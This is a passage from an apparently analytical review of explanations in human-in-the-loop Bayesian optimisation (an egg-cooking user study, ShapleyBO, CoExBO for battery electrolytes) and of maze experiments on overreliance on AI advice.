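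- *Rules* listed the settings to leave alone and a range for each of the others. By the paper's description, they also gave the predicted result with 95% bounds.
- *A chart* had a bar for each setting. The colour showed whether to tune it, and the bar's direction and length showed the expected effect on the result.
- *A text*, written by the language model GPT-4, told users to "maintain stability" for some settings and to fine-tune others within given ranges "for optimal performance". The team checked each text for factual errors.

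According to the paper, the text contained the same information as the rules. But the text template and the sample instructions to GPT-4 do not include a predicted result, and the description of the chart does not mention one. Two of the three formats therefore seem to have lacked the interval meant to warn users about a poor surrogate.

For the two-evaluation example, the template would produce "Fine-tune x between 3 and 5 for optimal performance." This sentence omits the rule's interval, −2 to 2, which shows that the surrogate has almost no information about that range, so the range sounds like a finding.

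### An ostrich egg

The simulated cooker used a formula for the time an egg takes to reach a given temperature at the edge of the yolk:

t = λ M^(2/3) ln[ r (T_water − T_egg) / (T_water − T_yolk) ]

M is the egg's mass, λ describes its thermal properties and r is the ratio of yolk to white. The three temperatures are those of the boiling water, the egg at the start and the edge of the yolk at the end. Altitude, the sixth setting, matters because water boils at a lower temperature higher up. An egg was perfect if its cooking time was between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. Participants could change the egg's mass and yolk, which a real cook cannot do, and this turned the formula into a tuning problem.

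The ostrich egg shows what they had to work with. Its mass and altitude were fixed.

| Setting | Optimiser's recommendation | Explanation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolk-to-white ratio | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Egg temperature (°C) | 32 | 32 to 34 | 34 |
| Yolk temperature (°C) | 63 | 61 to 62 | 62 |
| Thermal properties, λ | 35 | leave alone | 35 |

The formula gives a cooking time of 8 minutes 57 seconds for the optimiser's recommendation, which badly overcooks the egg. It gives 4 minutes 32 seconds for the correct values, and 2 minutes 52 seconds for the midpoints of the explained ranges, which undercooks the egg. The team designed the explanations this way so that participants would have to think and experiment instead of picking the middle of each range.

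The explanation also gives advice of its own. It contradicts the recommended yolk ratio and yolk temperature, and its ranges contain the right answer while covering only about one three-thousandth of the possible combinations of the three settings. A caption in the paper even calls the explanations "the recommendations of the advanced AI system". The experiment therefore tested whether people do better with more accurate advice, as well as with an explanation. A comparison group with a corrected recommendation and no explanation would have separated the two effects.

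### More perfect eggs

After a practice egg, every participant cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. They had up to five trials per egg, and after each trial the program showed them whether the egg was undercooked, perfect or overcooked, and whether it was close. The team randomly assigned 71 people to each format. The eggs came in random order, and nobody cooked the same one twice.

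| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Trials needed for success (0–4) | 2.39 | 1.47 to 1.72, depending on format |
| Trust, total score (19–95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I understood how the machine works" (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Own performance, self-rated (0–100) | 37.4 | 54.4 |

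The paper also gives average success rates per participant of 32% and 59%. Everyone cooked three eggs in each block, so these should match the overall rates of 29% and 54%. The paper does not explain why they differ, but the improvement is about the same either way.

Participants found the task less demanding with an explanation. The paper's overall workload score barely changes, from 44.8 to 44.1, but it counts a high rating of one's own performance as extra work. With that rating reversed, the score falls from about 49 to 43. The egg explanations, unlike the plots in Kaur's 2024 study, pointed to the right answer, so people could save effort without doing worse.

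Trust rose much less than performance. The questionnaire had 19 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, and the average answer rose from 3.1 to 3.2. This small increase is hardly excessive, given that users had nearly doubled their success rate with the system.

The results for understanding are less consistent. Agreement with the two statements in the table rose clearly, but the questionnaire's own scale for understanding and predictability stayed at 3.3. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt they understood the machine because they were getting good eggs. In Chromik's study of the illusion of explanatory depth, participants felt they understood less after poor test results.

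A test of understanding could have asked about λ. In the ostrich explanation, λ is a setting to leave alone. This meant that its value was already right, but a participant could easily conclude that it has little effect. The team's analysis found λ to be one of the two most sensitive settings. Raising it by 10% lengthens the cooking time by 10%, enough to overcook an otherwise perfect ostrich egg. A participant who thought λ hardly matters would have a false belief about the objective function and could still cook six perfect eggs.

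### Practice in the first block

Some of the improvement may come from practice. Before seeing any explanations, everyone had cooked four eggs, including the training egg, with feedback after every trial.

Someone who worked out the direction of each effect in the first block could use it in the second, because it is the same for every egg. Raising the yolk ratio or λ always lengthens the cooking time, and raising the egg's starting temperature always shortens it. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the eggs were too different for learning to help, which is true of the correct values but not of these directions.

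Two of the trust scores suggest that the order mattered. Familiarity with such systems rose from 2.1 to 2.4, as expected when people use a system for longer. The general tendency to trust automated systems also rose, from 2.8 to 3.0, though a few lines of advice about cooking an egg should have little effect on a general attitude.

Practice probably does not account for the whole improvement, because the explanations narrowed the search so much. But the study had no group that cooked all six eggs without explanations, so we cannot tell how much practice contributed. If such a group had improved from 29% to 40%, the explanations would account for 14 of the 25 percentage points gained.

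### No difference between the formats

The three formats did not differ significantly in success, trials, trust, understanding or workload. All three groups had the blocks in the same order, so the order does not affect this comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that practitioners can follow users' preferences when choosing a format.

With 71 people per format and success rates that varied as much as these did, the study was likely to detect a difference between two formats only if it was at least about 15 percentage points. The data therefore don't rule out a smaller difference, which could still matter to an engineer who pays for every trial.

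The comparison also did not test whether the predicted interval helps people reject bad advice when the surrogate is unreliable. All of the advice was good, so there was no reason to expect people who saw the interval to do better than those who did not. Results might well differ between the formats if some explanations were wrong.

### What 55.7% can show

Chakraborty and colleagues write that they "found no evidence of over-reliance in explanations in our setting". They base this on one statistic. Among successful results, 55.7% of participants tried only values within the explained ranges, and the other 44.3% also tried values outside them.

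Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a standard scheme for experiments in which people give an answer, see the AI's advice and then decide whether to change their answer:

| | Person changes their answer | Person keeps their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Person wrong at first, AI right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

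Overreliance can occur only in the first row. Its rate is the share of cases in that row where a person changed a right answer to a wrong one. The egg study's explanations were truthful, so it had no cases in that row and the rate is undefined. Participants who stayed within the ranges were rightly relying on correct advice.

The figure measures agreement with the advice. In their review, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or changes of mind, because such measures do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish between measuring how much people rely on AI and whether they do so appropriately.

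The percentage is also based only on successes. If it refers to eggs, participants stayed within the ranges for about 192 of the 344 perfect eggs. The paper does not report how often they did so for the 295 eggs that failed, so they could have followed the explanations for anywhere from 30% to 76% of all eggs. The failures matter because some of the least critical users probably failed. Someone who cooked the ostrich egg at the midpoints and then made only tiny changes could have failed five times without leaving the ranges.

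Trying other values is also weak evidence of independent judgement. The slider for the ostrich egg's yolk temperature started at 63 °C, outside the explanation's range of 61 to 62 °C. Anyone who adjusted one slider at a time and left this one until later would count as departing from the explanation, even if they intended to follow it.

People could also succeed by trial and error, because the result depended only on the cooking time. For the ostrich egg, a yolk ratio of 0.7 and a λ of 27 give a perfect egg in 4 minutes 31 seconds without changing either temperature. This solution changes the one setting that the explanation marked as best left alone.

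The optimiser in the study recommended wrong settings, but participants had to move at least one slider before they could cook, so they could not simply accept the recommendation. The team could still have measured how close participants stayed to the wrong values in the first block, but the paper does not report this. Such a measure might have shown overreliance on the recommendation, though not on an explanation.

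### The case for the authors' reading

Chakraborty and colleagues limit their claim to their own setting. They note that the high fidelity of the explanations may have increased trust, and their conclusion about formats applies to truthful explanations. They add that underreliance can do more harm than overreliance. The interviews with AutoML users give this some support, since several practitioners avoided optimisers that might have helped them. The experiment is useful because it shows that ordinary people can use good advice from an optimiser.

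The feedback also makes severe overreliance less likely in this task. If an explanation had been wrong, participants would have seen a bad egg within seconds and had four more chances. Many did try values outside the ranges, whatever their reasons. An engineer who waits a week for each result, or who uses the explanation to narrow the next search, has much less opportunity to notice an error.

The paper notes that participants were also unlikely to have had strong expectations about which settings mattered. The study therefore could not test whether a specialist would recognise a bad range or accept it because it fits a favourite theory.

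The paper lists other limitations. Industrial systems can have more than 25 settings, and three eggs with an explanation may be too few to reveal differences between the formats. The team did not measure how long people took, and relied on self-reports for trust and understanding. They recommend more objective measures of understanding.

### Tests that include wrong explanations

The same group's other user study did not include wrong explanations either. In *Comparative Explanations*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025) tested preferential Bayesian optimisation, in which the optimiser shows a person two candidates at a time and learns from their choice. Five AI researchers made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. Their average score rose from 1.69 to 1.83, which matched the score of a simulated user who always chose correctly. The order was again fixed, so practice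 may have helped.

The explanations in that study would also be easy to misread. They listed reasons for each candidate in green and reasons against it in red. A result counted as a reason for a candidate if the surrogate was more sensitive to it near that candidate than near the other. High sensitivity means that a change in the result would greatly change the predicted preference, not that the result is good. A reader could mistake the green list for a list of strengths, but the study did not test how participants understood it.

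Researchers have used wrong advice and misleading explanations with other kinds of AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. People tended to rely on their own intuition, and fewer of those shown bogus explanations followed the AI. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to the egg experiment, because most people have much less intuition about the thermal properties of an ostrich egg than about a pop song.

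*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should report results for correct and incorrect advice separately. In its two comparisons, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points overall. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people reject bad advice, though readers might have concluded that they did from the overall figures alone.

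The egg cooker could support a similar test. Suppose the ostrich explanation had given a yolk ratio of 0.8 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged. Every combination within the ranges would then take at least 7 minutes and overcook the egg. Researchers could give this explanation to some participants and the accurate one to others, and count how many of the five trials each group spent within the ranges. They could also compare the formats to see whether people who saw a wide predicted interval gave up on the false range sooner.

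## Explaining each proposal: a back exosuit and a battery electrolyte

Participants in the egg study read an explanation of a finished search. Two other systems explain each proposal while the search is running, so that an expert can reject it or choose a different one. ShapleyBO, by Rodemann and colleagues, shows how much a proposal depends on the surrogate predicting a good result and how much on uncertainty about that result. CoExBO, presented in *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024), explains two candidates and lets the expert choose between them. ShapleyBO helped a well-informed artificial expert in simulations, and four battery researchers chose better with CoExBO's explanations than without them. Neither study measured over-trust, although Adachi and colleagues noticed signs of it in their experts.

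### Splitting the credit for a proposal

An optimiser looking for a low result can propose the setting with the lowest confidence bound, μ − λσ. ShapleyBO takes the difference between this score and the average score over the search space, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the inputs. A negative share means that the input's proposed value lowered the score, which counts in favour of the proposal.

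The Shapley value is linear, so each share splits into a part for the predicted result and a part for uncertainty. Write μ(S) for the surrogate's average predicted mean when the inputs in a group S take their proposed values and the others vary, and σ(S) for the average standard deviation. When input j joins the group, the score changes by

[μ(S ∪ {j}) − λσ(S ∪ {j})] − [μ(S) − λσ(S)] = [μ(S ∪ {j}) − μ(S)] − λ[σ(S ∪ {j}) − σ(S)]

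This is true for every group, and the Shapley formula gives each group the same weight whichever quantity it divides. The weighted sum over all groups is therefore

φⱼ(score) = φⱼ(μ) − λφⱼ(σ)

The first term is the credit for exploitation and the second is the credit for exploration.

Suppose an exosuit has one setting for help with lifting and one for help with lowering, and the optimiser wants the least discomfort, with λ = 2. Over the whole search space, the predicted discomfort averages 50 and its standard deviation averages 10, so the average score is 50 − 20 = 30. The surrogate predicts 34 for proposal A, with a standard deviation of 5, and 52 for proposal B, with a standard deviation of 14. Both proposals score 24, which is 6 below the average. The shares might be as follows:

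| Proposal and setting | Credit for predicted discomfort | Credit for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lifting | −11 | +7 | −4 |
| A, lowering | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| B, lifting | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| B, lowering | +3 | −5 | −2 |

Someone who saw only the totals would get the same explanation for both proposals. The split shows that the optimiser proposes A because the surrogate predicts less discomfort there. It proposes B because the result is unusually uncertain, even though the surrogate predicts slightly more discomfort than average. A wearer who sees the split, tries B and dislikes it has no reason to conclude, as some of Chan's designers did after a bad proposal, that the optimiser is broken.

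Rodemann and colleagues checked the method on functions whose shape they knew. In one test, the result was θ₁² + 2θ₂², so the second input had more effect on it, while the measurement noise depended almost entirely on the first. The optimiser also had to avoid noisy settings, which added a penalty for estimated noise to the score. The penalty is a third term in the sum, so linearity splits it off in the same way. These were the shares for the first proposal:

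| Input | Predicted result | Uncertainty | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | −100.2 | 2.4 | −13.9 | −111.8 |
| θ₂ | −163.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | −159.4 |

The optimiser chose this setting mainly for its low predicted result. Uncertainty counted slightly against it, because the proposal was less uncertain than the average setting. Averaged over 60 iterations and 30 runs, the contributions to the predicted result were −157.7 for θ₂ and −48.5 for θ₁, and the contributions to avoiding noise were −87.3 for θ₁ and about 0.2 for θ₂. Both patterns match how the team built the function.

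In a second test, with four inputs and λ = 10, uncertainty contributed more to the early proposals and the predicted result contributed more to the later ones. By the 59th iteration, the proposals were less uncertain than average, so the optimiser was no longer choosing them to explore.

### What the split leaves out

A reader could wrongly take a low credit for exploration to mean that the prediction is reliable. Suppose a third proposal has a predicted discomfort of 34 and a standard deviation of 9. ShapleyBO would give uncertainty a negative contribution, because 9 is below the average of 10, and would explain the proposal as pure exploitation. Yet the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 52, which includes the average discomfort of 50. Early in a search, almost every prediction is very uncertain, so one can be less uncertain than average and still be close to a guess. The user needs to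 see the standard deviation as well as the shares.

"We try this because it is good" also needs a qualification, because the credit for exploitation comes from the surrogate's predicted mean, which is mostly the prior when the proposed setting is far from any evaluation. The 2024 version of the ShapleyBO paper proposes a partial remedy, which is to fit the surrogate with a range of prior means and measure the gap between the highest and lowest predictions at the proposed setting. A large gap shows that the prediction depends on a value chosen before the search. ShapleyBO can report this gap as a separate reason for a proposal, called model uncertainty.

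So far the remedy works only for functions with one input, so it cannot divide model uncertainty among several inputs. It also does not account for uncertainty about the kernel. Rodemann and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the shares stay stable under a different kernel or prior mean. Until someone answers it, a user who sees a chart with the lifting setting as the main reason for a proposal cannot tell whether the chart would look the same under another reasonable surrogate.

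### Fifteen wearers and an artificial expert

The main application is a soft exosuit that helps its wearer bend down and lift. In an earlier experiment, 15 healthy people lifted a 2 kg load with different pairs of settings and said which setting they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each person would like every combination of lifting and lowering assistance. They then used the estimate as the objective function in a simulation. Each search began with three evaluations and ran for ten iterations, and the team repeated the search 40 times.

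The "human" in these simulated searches was a second Bayesian optimiser, and none of the 15 people took part or saw an explanation. The second optimiser started with 90 data points, compared with three for the main optimiser, to represent what a person already knows. It also had a larger λ (200 instead of 20), so it put more weight on exploration.

For each proposal, this artificial expert calculated the ratio of the lifting setting's credit to the lowering setting's credit, using only the credit for the predicted result. It accepted the proposal if

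1/β < (ratio for the proposal) / (average ratio in the expert's own search) < β

with β = 2. If lifting had on average earned 1.5 times as much credit as lowering in the expert's own search, it accepted ratios between 0.75 and 3. Otherwise it replaced the proposal with one of its own. The rule is crude, because two shares that both favour a proposal give the same ratio as two shares of the same size that both count against it.

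The team compared this arrangement with four others:

- the optimiser worked alone;
- the artificial expert worked alone;
- the expert replaced every second proposal;
- the expert judged each proposal by the ratio of the two settings themselves, without Shapley values.

For all 15 people, the team with Shapley values found better settings on average than the other four arrangements, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them. The last comparison is the most informative because the expert had the same knowledge and a similar rule, and only the information it applied the rule to was different. However, the two rules may have triggered different numbers of interventions, which could explain some of the advantage.

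The advantage also depended on how much the expert knew. In the 2024 supplement, all three teams of expert and optimiser did worse than the optimiser alone when the artificial expert started with far fewer data points. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the human needs some advantage in knowledge. An explanation gives people grounds for overruling the optimiser, and people who know little may overrule it when it is right. The results were similar with different values of β and λ, and with a rule that the program learned from earlier searches.

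The simulation shows that Shapley values contain information a knowledgeable user could exploit, but not whether a real user would, because the artificial expert read every share exactly as defined. Only a few per cent of Kaur's respondents accurately described the score axis on the plots they saw, and users of ShapleyBO would have to understand two kinds of credit and a sign convention in which negative is good.

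MCML (2025), the Munich machine-learning centre where several of the team work, describes ShapleyBO as turning the optimiser's next move into "a short, readable rationale". Nobody has yet tested how readable these rationales are. CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, says the next step is to study how people interact with explained suggestions.

### Choosing between two candidates

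In CoExBO, the expert compares two settings, which is a smaller task than designing a new one. Adachi and colleagues argue that people are better at comparing two options than at putting numbers on what they know. A chemist may find one mixture more promising than another for reasons that the program's few inputs do not capture.

Before the search starts, the expert compares random pairs of settings, 100 of them in the experiments. A second Gaussian process, the preference model, learns from these answers how likely each setting is to beat the others. Each round then runs as follows:

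1. The program picks one candidate with an ordinary acquisition function and another with a version that also uses the preference model.
2. It shows maps of the surrogate's predictions, the surrogate's uncertainty and the expert's estimated preferences, drawn for the two inputs with the largest Shapley values. Bar charts show how much each input adds to the predicted mean, standard deviation and acquisition score of each candidate.
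3. The expert chooses a candidate.
4. The program evaluates that candidate and updates both models.
5. It tells the expert how likely the choice was to be right.

Both systems therefore separate predicted performance from uncertainty. ShapleyBO explains one proposal that the user can replace, while CoExBO explains two and accepts either.

In the paper's illustration, the program asks which of two candidates will give the larger result, and the user picks one because it "explores more uncertain region". That is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show which result will be larger. The preference model would still record the choice as a belief that this candidate gives the larger result. An explanation that makes users think about exploration could therefore lead the program to record beliefs they don't hold, unless the program asks for their reasons separately.

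### How the expert's influence fades

The second candidate comes from a weighted average of two predictions, one from the surrogate and one from the preference model. The weight on the expert's preferences at a given setting is

w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²), with σ_e² = v + γt²σ_f²

Here σ_f² is the surrogate's variance, v is the preference model's variance, t is the round number, and γ sets how fast the expert's influence fades. If the expert gave few or inconsistent answers, v is large and the weight is small. The term γt²σ_f² grows in every round and lowers the weight further.

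Because v cannot be negative, the weight is never more than 1/(1 + γt²). With γ = 0.01, as in the experiments, the expert's preferences count for at most 99% in round 1, 50% in round 10, 20% in round 20 and 6% in round 40. The rationale is that expert knowledge helps most at the start, when the surrogate has few results.

As the weight approaches zero, the second candidate moves towards the first, until the two are almost the same and the expert's choice hardly matters. This is the basis of CoExBO's *no-harm guarantee* that, in the long run, the search converges at the same rate as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, even if the expert's beliefs are wrong.

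Adachi and colleagues also simulated an expert who tended to choose the worse candidate. After 100 iterations on a four-dimensional test function, CoExBO's results were within the margin of error of the ordinary search's.

The paper makes the stronger claim that when experts have good beliefs, their candidate has lower regret than the ordinary one. The proof does not establish this, because it divides an upper bound on one regret by an upper bound on the other, and we can infer little from that about the ratio of the regrets. Suppose the ordinary candidate's regret is 1 and its bound is 10, while the expert's candidate has a regret of 4 and a bound of 5. The ratio of the bounds is one half, but the expert's candidate has four times the regret. The long-run guarantee has better support, because it follows from the fading weight.

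### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects the search from the expert's mistakes, but the expert can still be misled by errors in the surrogate. The theorem assumes that the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are accurate enough for the true result at every setting to lie within a stated number of standard deviations of the prediction. After ten evaluations, the kernel may be badly wrong, and ten results are far too few to check the calibration.

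Suppose that after ten evaluations a chemist sees on the surrogate's map that the predicted conductivity of a battery electrolyte is flat above a certain salt concentration. The chemist concludes that more salt makes no difference and uses this in another project. The search may later try a high concentration, find an excellent mixture and converge as the theorem guarantees, but by then the chemist has already used the false conclusion in the other project.

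The guarantee also offers little protection in a short search. Adachi and colleagues state that it applies once γt² is much larger than 1, but with their value of γ, γt² doesn't reach 1 until round 10. Before then, a mistaken expert can make the search slower than it would have been without help. This matters for costly experiments, which may allow only 20 evaluations in total.

The schedule can also work against a good expert, because it depends on the number of rounds and not on whether the surrogate has become accurate. If the surrogate is still wrong in round 20, a chemist's correct preferences count for at most a fifth of the combined prediction. The chemist can still choose between the two candidates, but both come mainly from the faulty surrogate.

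Adachi and colleagues note that some other methods for combining experts with optimisers let a person correct the optimiser's proposals but give no worst-case guarantee. Others have the optimiser add exploratory proposals to a person's manual search, which guarantees convergence but makes it slower than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. None of these guarantees covers what people come to believe about settings nobody has evaluated.

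### Four battery researchers

Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with four battery researchers. The task was to find the electrolyte (the liquid that carries ions between a battery's electrodes) with the highest ionic conductivity. The three inputs were the concentration of a lithium salt and two ratios that set the mix of solvents. The test covered two families of mixtures, and all four knew one family well but none knew the other.

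The researchers fitted a formula to published laboratory measurements, added random noise and used the result as the objective function. The experts were real, but each result came from the formula rather than a laboratory experiment. The advantage is that the team knew the true conductivity of every mixture, including those the experts rejected.

The study compared CoExBO with and without its explanations, changing nothing else. The egg study had no such comparison. With explanations, the battery researchers picked the better candidate more often and the search found good mixtures sooner, for both the familiar and the unfamiliar family. CoExBO with explanations also did better than eight other methods, including an ordinary optimiser and the experts' own manual search.

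The evidence is still thin. The paper shows accuracy only in charts, and four participants are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The paper does not report the order in which they worked with and without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the effect. It also counts the maps, the bar charts and the feedback on past choices as explanations, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

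The difference was clearest late in the search, when accuracy stayed steady with explanations and fluctuated without them. Adachi and colleagues suggest that the Shapley values helped experts tell the two candidates apart as they grew more similar. But choosing the worse of two nearly identical mixtures does little harm to the search, so accuracy matters less in late rounds than in early ones.

Experts can make more accurate choices without judging better when to trust the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate favours the better candidate in 80% of rounds, and an expert working from chemistry alone would be right in 70%. If explanations persuade the expert to follow the surrogate every time, accuracy rises to 80%, but the expert no longer contributes anything. To rule out such deference, researchers would have to look at the rounds in which the surrogate favoured the worse candidate and count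 how often the experts chose the other one. The team knew the true function and could have done this, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

Two participants made opposite errors. One at first relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions, which the paper calls automation bias, and the other kept following their own preferences even after the surrogate had improved. According to the paper, CoExBO explains its process and holds users accountable for their accuracy, and earlier research found that both can reduce automation bias. The paper gives no figures showing that the first participant's reliance fell to a suitable level. For the second participant, it points to the no-harm guarantee, which limits the damage to the search but doesn't change the participant's mind.

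The paper also contains one of the few direct observations of over-trust in an optimiser. Adachi and colleagues saw a tendency among their experts to expect the surrogate and its explanations to provide an "'oracle' understanding of the whole scientific process". They stress that explanations cannot do this when the surrogate has so few data. The observation is valuable because the experts were working in their own field. But the paper does not report how many of the four had this expectation, how strongly, or whether it was weaker without the explanations.

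Adachi and colleagues say that CoExBO reduces over-trust by making the optimiser less mysterious. This is plausible, since a map of the standard deviation shows where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. But the explanations may instead have encouraged over-trust, because maps and ranked bars look like findings about chemistry. The study compared the experts' choices with and without explanations but did not measure what they believed, so it does not show which effect the explanations had.

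An example from the paper shows how experts' prior beliefs can affect their judgement of an explanation. The ordinary candidate had the higher acquisition score, but the Shapley values for the other candidate gave more weight to the lithium salt, which chemists regard as the key ingredient. The paper describes that attribution as more reasonable. It may be, but it explains how the surrogate scored the mixture, and a mixture with a sensible-looking explanation can still conduct badly.

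The paper also says that accurate Shapley rankings improve the experts' knowledge. But if experts use their knowledge of chemistry to judge the explanations, and then use the explanations to revise that knowledge, an error in either can persist, and only a new evaluation can reveal it.

### Feedback on past choices

After each evaluation, CoExBO shows the expert the probability that their choice was right. In the paper's example, it shows 0.761 ± 0.201 with the message "You probably made the right decision. Keep it up!"

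Feedback of this kind could correct over-trust, as test results did for Chromik's online participants. But CoExBO evaluates only the chosen candidate, so it has no result for the other one. It refits the surrogate with the new result and calculates the probability that the chosen candidate is better, so the feedback is another prediction from the surrogate.

Suppose the chosen electrolyte has a conductivity of 8. The rejected one is unlike anything tested, so the surrogate predicts the average so far, 6, with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring measurement noise, the choice was right if the rejected mixture's conductivity is below 8, which has a probability of about 84%. If its true conductivity is 11, the expert chose wrongly but still gets positive feedback from the program. Similar mistakes will get the same feedback until someone tests a mixture like the rejected one.

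The score also gives experts a reason to agree with the surrogate. Adachi and colleagues cite research on accountability which suggests that people rely on automation less blindly when they must answer for their accuracy. In CoExBO, however, the surrogate estimates that accuracy, so an expert can get good scores by picking whichever candidate has the higher predicted mean. An expert who picks the more uncertain candidate to learn something may get a poor score for a useful experiment.

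Showing the margin of error helps, since a reader can see that 0.761 ± 0.201 is far from certain. But the margin comes from the surrogate's variance and is too narrow if the surrogate is overconfident. Evaluating the rejected candidate every few rounds would give the expert some real feedback. Each check would use an evaluation, but it would also give the surrogate data in a region that the expert and the optimiser might otherwise avoid.

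### Later methods

Since 2024, researchers have concentrated on getting more useful information from experts. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), experts choose from candidates that the program selects for expected usefulness and variety. The paper includes case studies with human experts in bioprocess and reactor design. The variety gives experts a real choice, whereas CoExBO's two candidates become nearly the same as its schedule advances.

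Some of the researchers behind CoExBO later worked with Wenjie Xu on a method in which the expert accepts or rejects proposed designs. It replaces the fixed schedule with a level of trust in the expert that it learns from the results. The better the expert's advice proves, the longer they can keep their influence. This removes one weakness of CoExBO, but the method adjusts only the program's trust in the person. It does not address how far the person should trust the surrogate.

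Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, treat the expert's comparisons as noisy measurements of the objective function. CoExBO uses a comparison to decide what to evaluate next, and keeps its preference model separate from the surrogate. The newer method puts comparisons and evaluations into a single surrogate. If f(x) and f(x′) are the true results at two settings, and higher is better, it assumes that the expert prefers x with probability

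Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 s) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s measures how unreliable the expert's judgements are. If x is better by 2 units and s is 1, the expert chooses it about 92% of the time. If s is 5, this falls to about 61%, so each answer tells the program much less. The program estimates s from the data together with the surrogate's other parameters.

In each round, the program chooses either an evaluation or a comparison, whichever is expected to improve its final recommendation more per unit of cost. It did substantially better than CoExBO on standard benchmark functions. When comparisons were expensive or unreliable, it relied on evaluations and performed like ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

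This design makes the surrogate harder to interpret. An expert's comparisons can reduce its standard deviation, as evaluations do, even in a region that nobody has tested. If an expert believes a certain solvent is harmful and says so in several comparisons, the surrogate will predict poor results for mixtures that contain it. An explanation of those predictions would show the solvent as harmful, and the expert could take this as independent confirmation. A plot from such a model should therefore distinguish regions with real evaluations from those with only opinions.

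## Experiments on getting people to check an explanation

CoExBO's feedback to battery experts came from the surrogate, so it could not reveal the surrogate's errors. People can find those errors only by checking an explanation against something else. Experiments with other kinds of AI suggest that people check more often when checking is quick and makes mistakes obvious. Checking an optimiser's explanation is harder because the only conclusive check is another costly evaluation.

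### Mazes with a wrong exit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some workers saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route to the exit as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

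The team measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Random guessing would give 25%. Workers practised with feedback but got none during the test. The test had either 30 small and medium mazes with six wrong suggestions in total, or 15 large mazes with three. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the first three shared many of them.

| Study | People | What the team varied | Overreliance |
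|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone or with a highlighted route | Lower with the route in large mazes, no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions | Lower with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | Five displays, in large mazes | 0% when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |
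| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | Not measured |

The written directions were lists such as "left, up, right, up". People who got these directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

The paper shows most of the overreliance rates only in charts. The only rate in its text is the 0%, which is based on 45 decisions by 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. The tables give statistical estimates that appear, from their size, to be differences in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the first study's large mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route as with it. An effect that size would cut a rate of 50% to 15%. The odds were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus as with the large one.

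The evidence that the route made no difference in small mazes is weak. Vasconcelos and colleagues say this result confirms their prediction, but the estimate is very imprecise. It is consistent with the route multiplying the odds by five or dividing them by nearly nine.

### Weighing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people engage with a task when the benefit seems worth the effort. A person can engage by solving the task alone or verifying the AI's suggestion, or can accept the suggestion with no effort. On this account, many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Written directions through the maze have this problem because the reader must trace every step.

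The reasoning amounts to a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, b is the benefit of correcting it and c is the cost of the check. In the bonus study, four of the 16 suggestions were wrong, so p was 0.25, and with a bonus of 50 cents a check was worth 12.5 cents on average. The workers earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so it made sense to spend up to about 38 seconds checking. With a bonus of 1 cent, it made sense to spend less than a second. Anyone who checked carefully for a cent must have had another reason, and some participants did say they enjoyed the mazes.

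The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore value explanations that save them effort, although this does not prove that they weigh effort before each decision.

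The account also rests on a task the team adopted after another had failed. They had preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not appear to be large, so the team stopped early and did not report the figures. They argue that even the longer passages were too easy, because many participants skimmed them. That may be right, but the account can explain almost any null result this way unless researchers separately measure how much effort checking takes.

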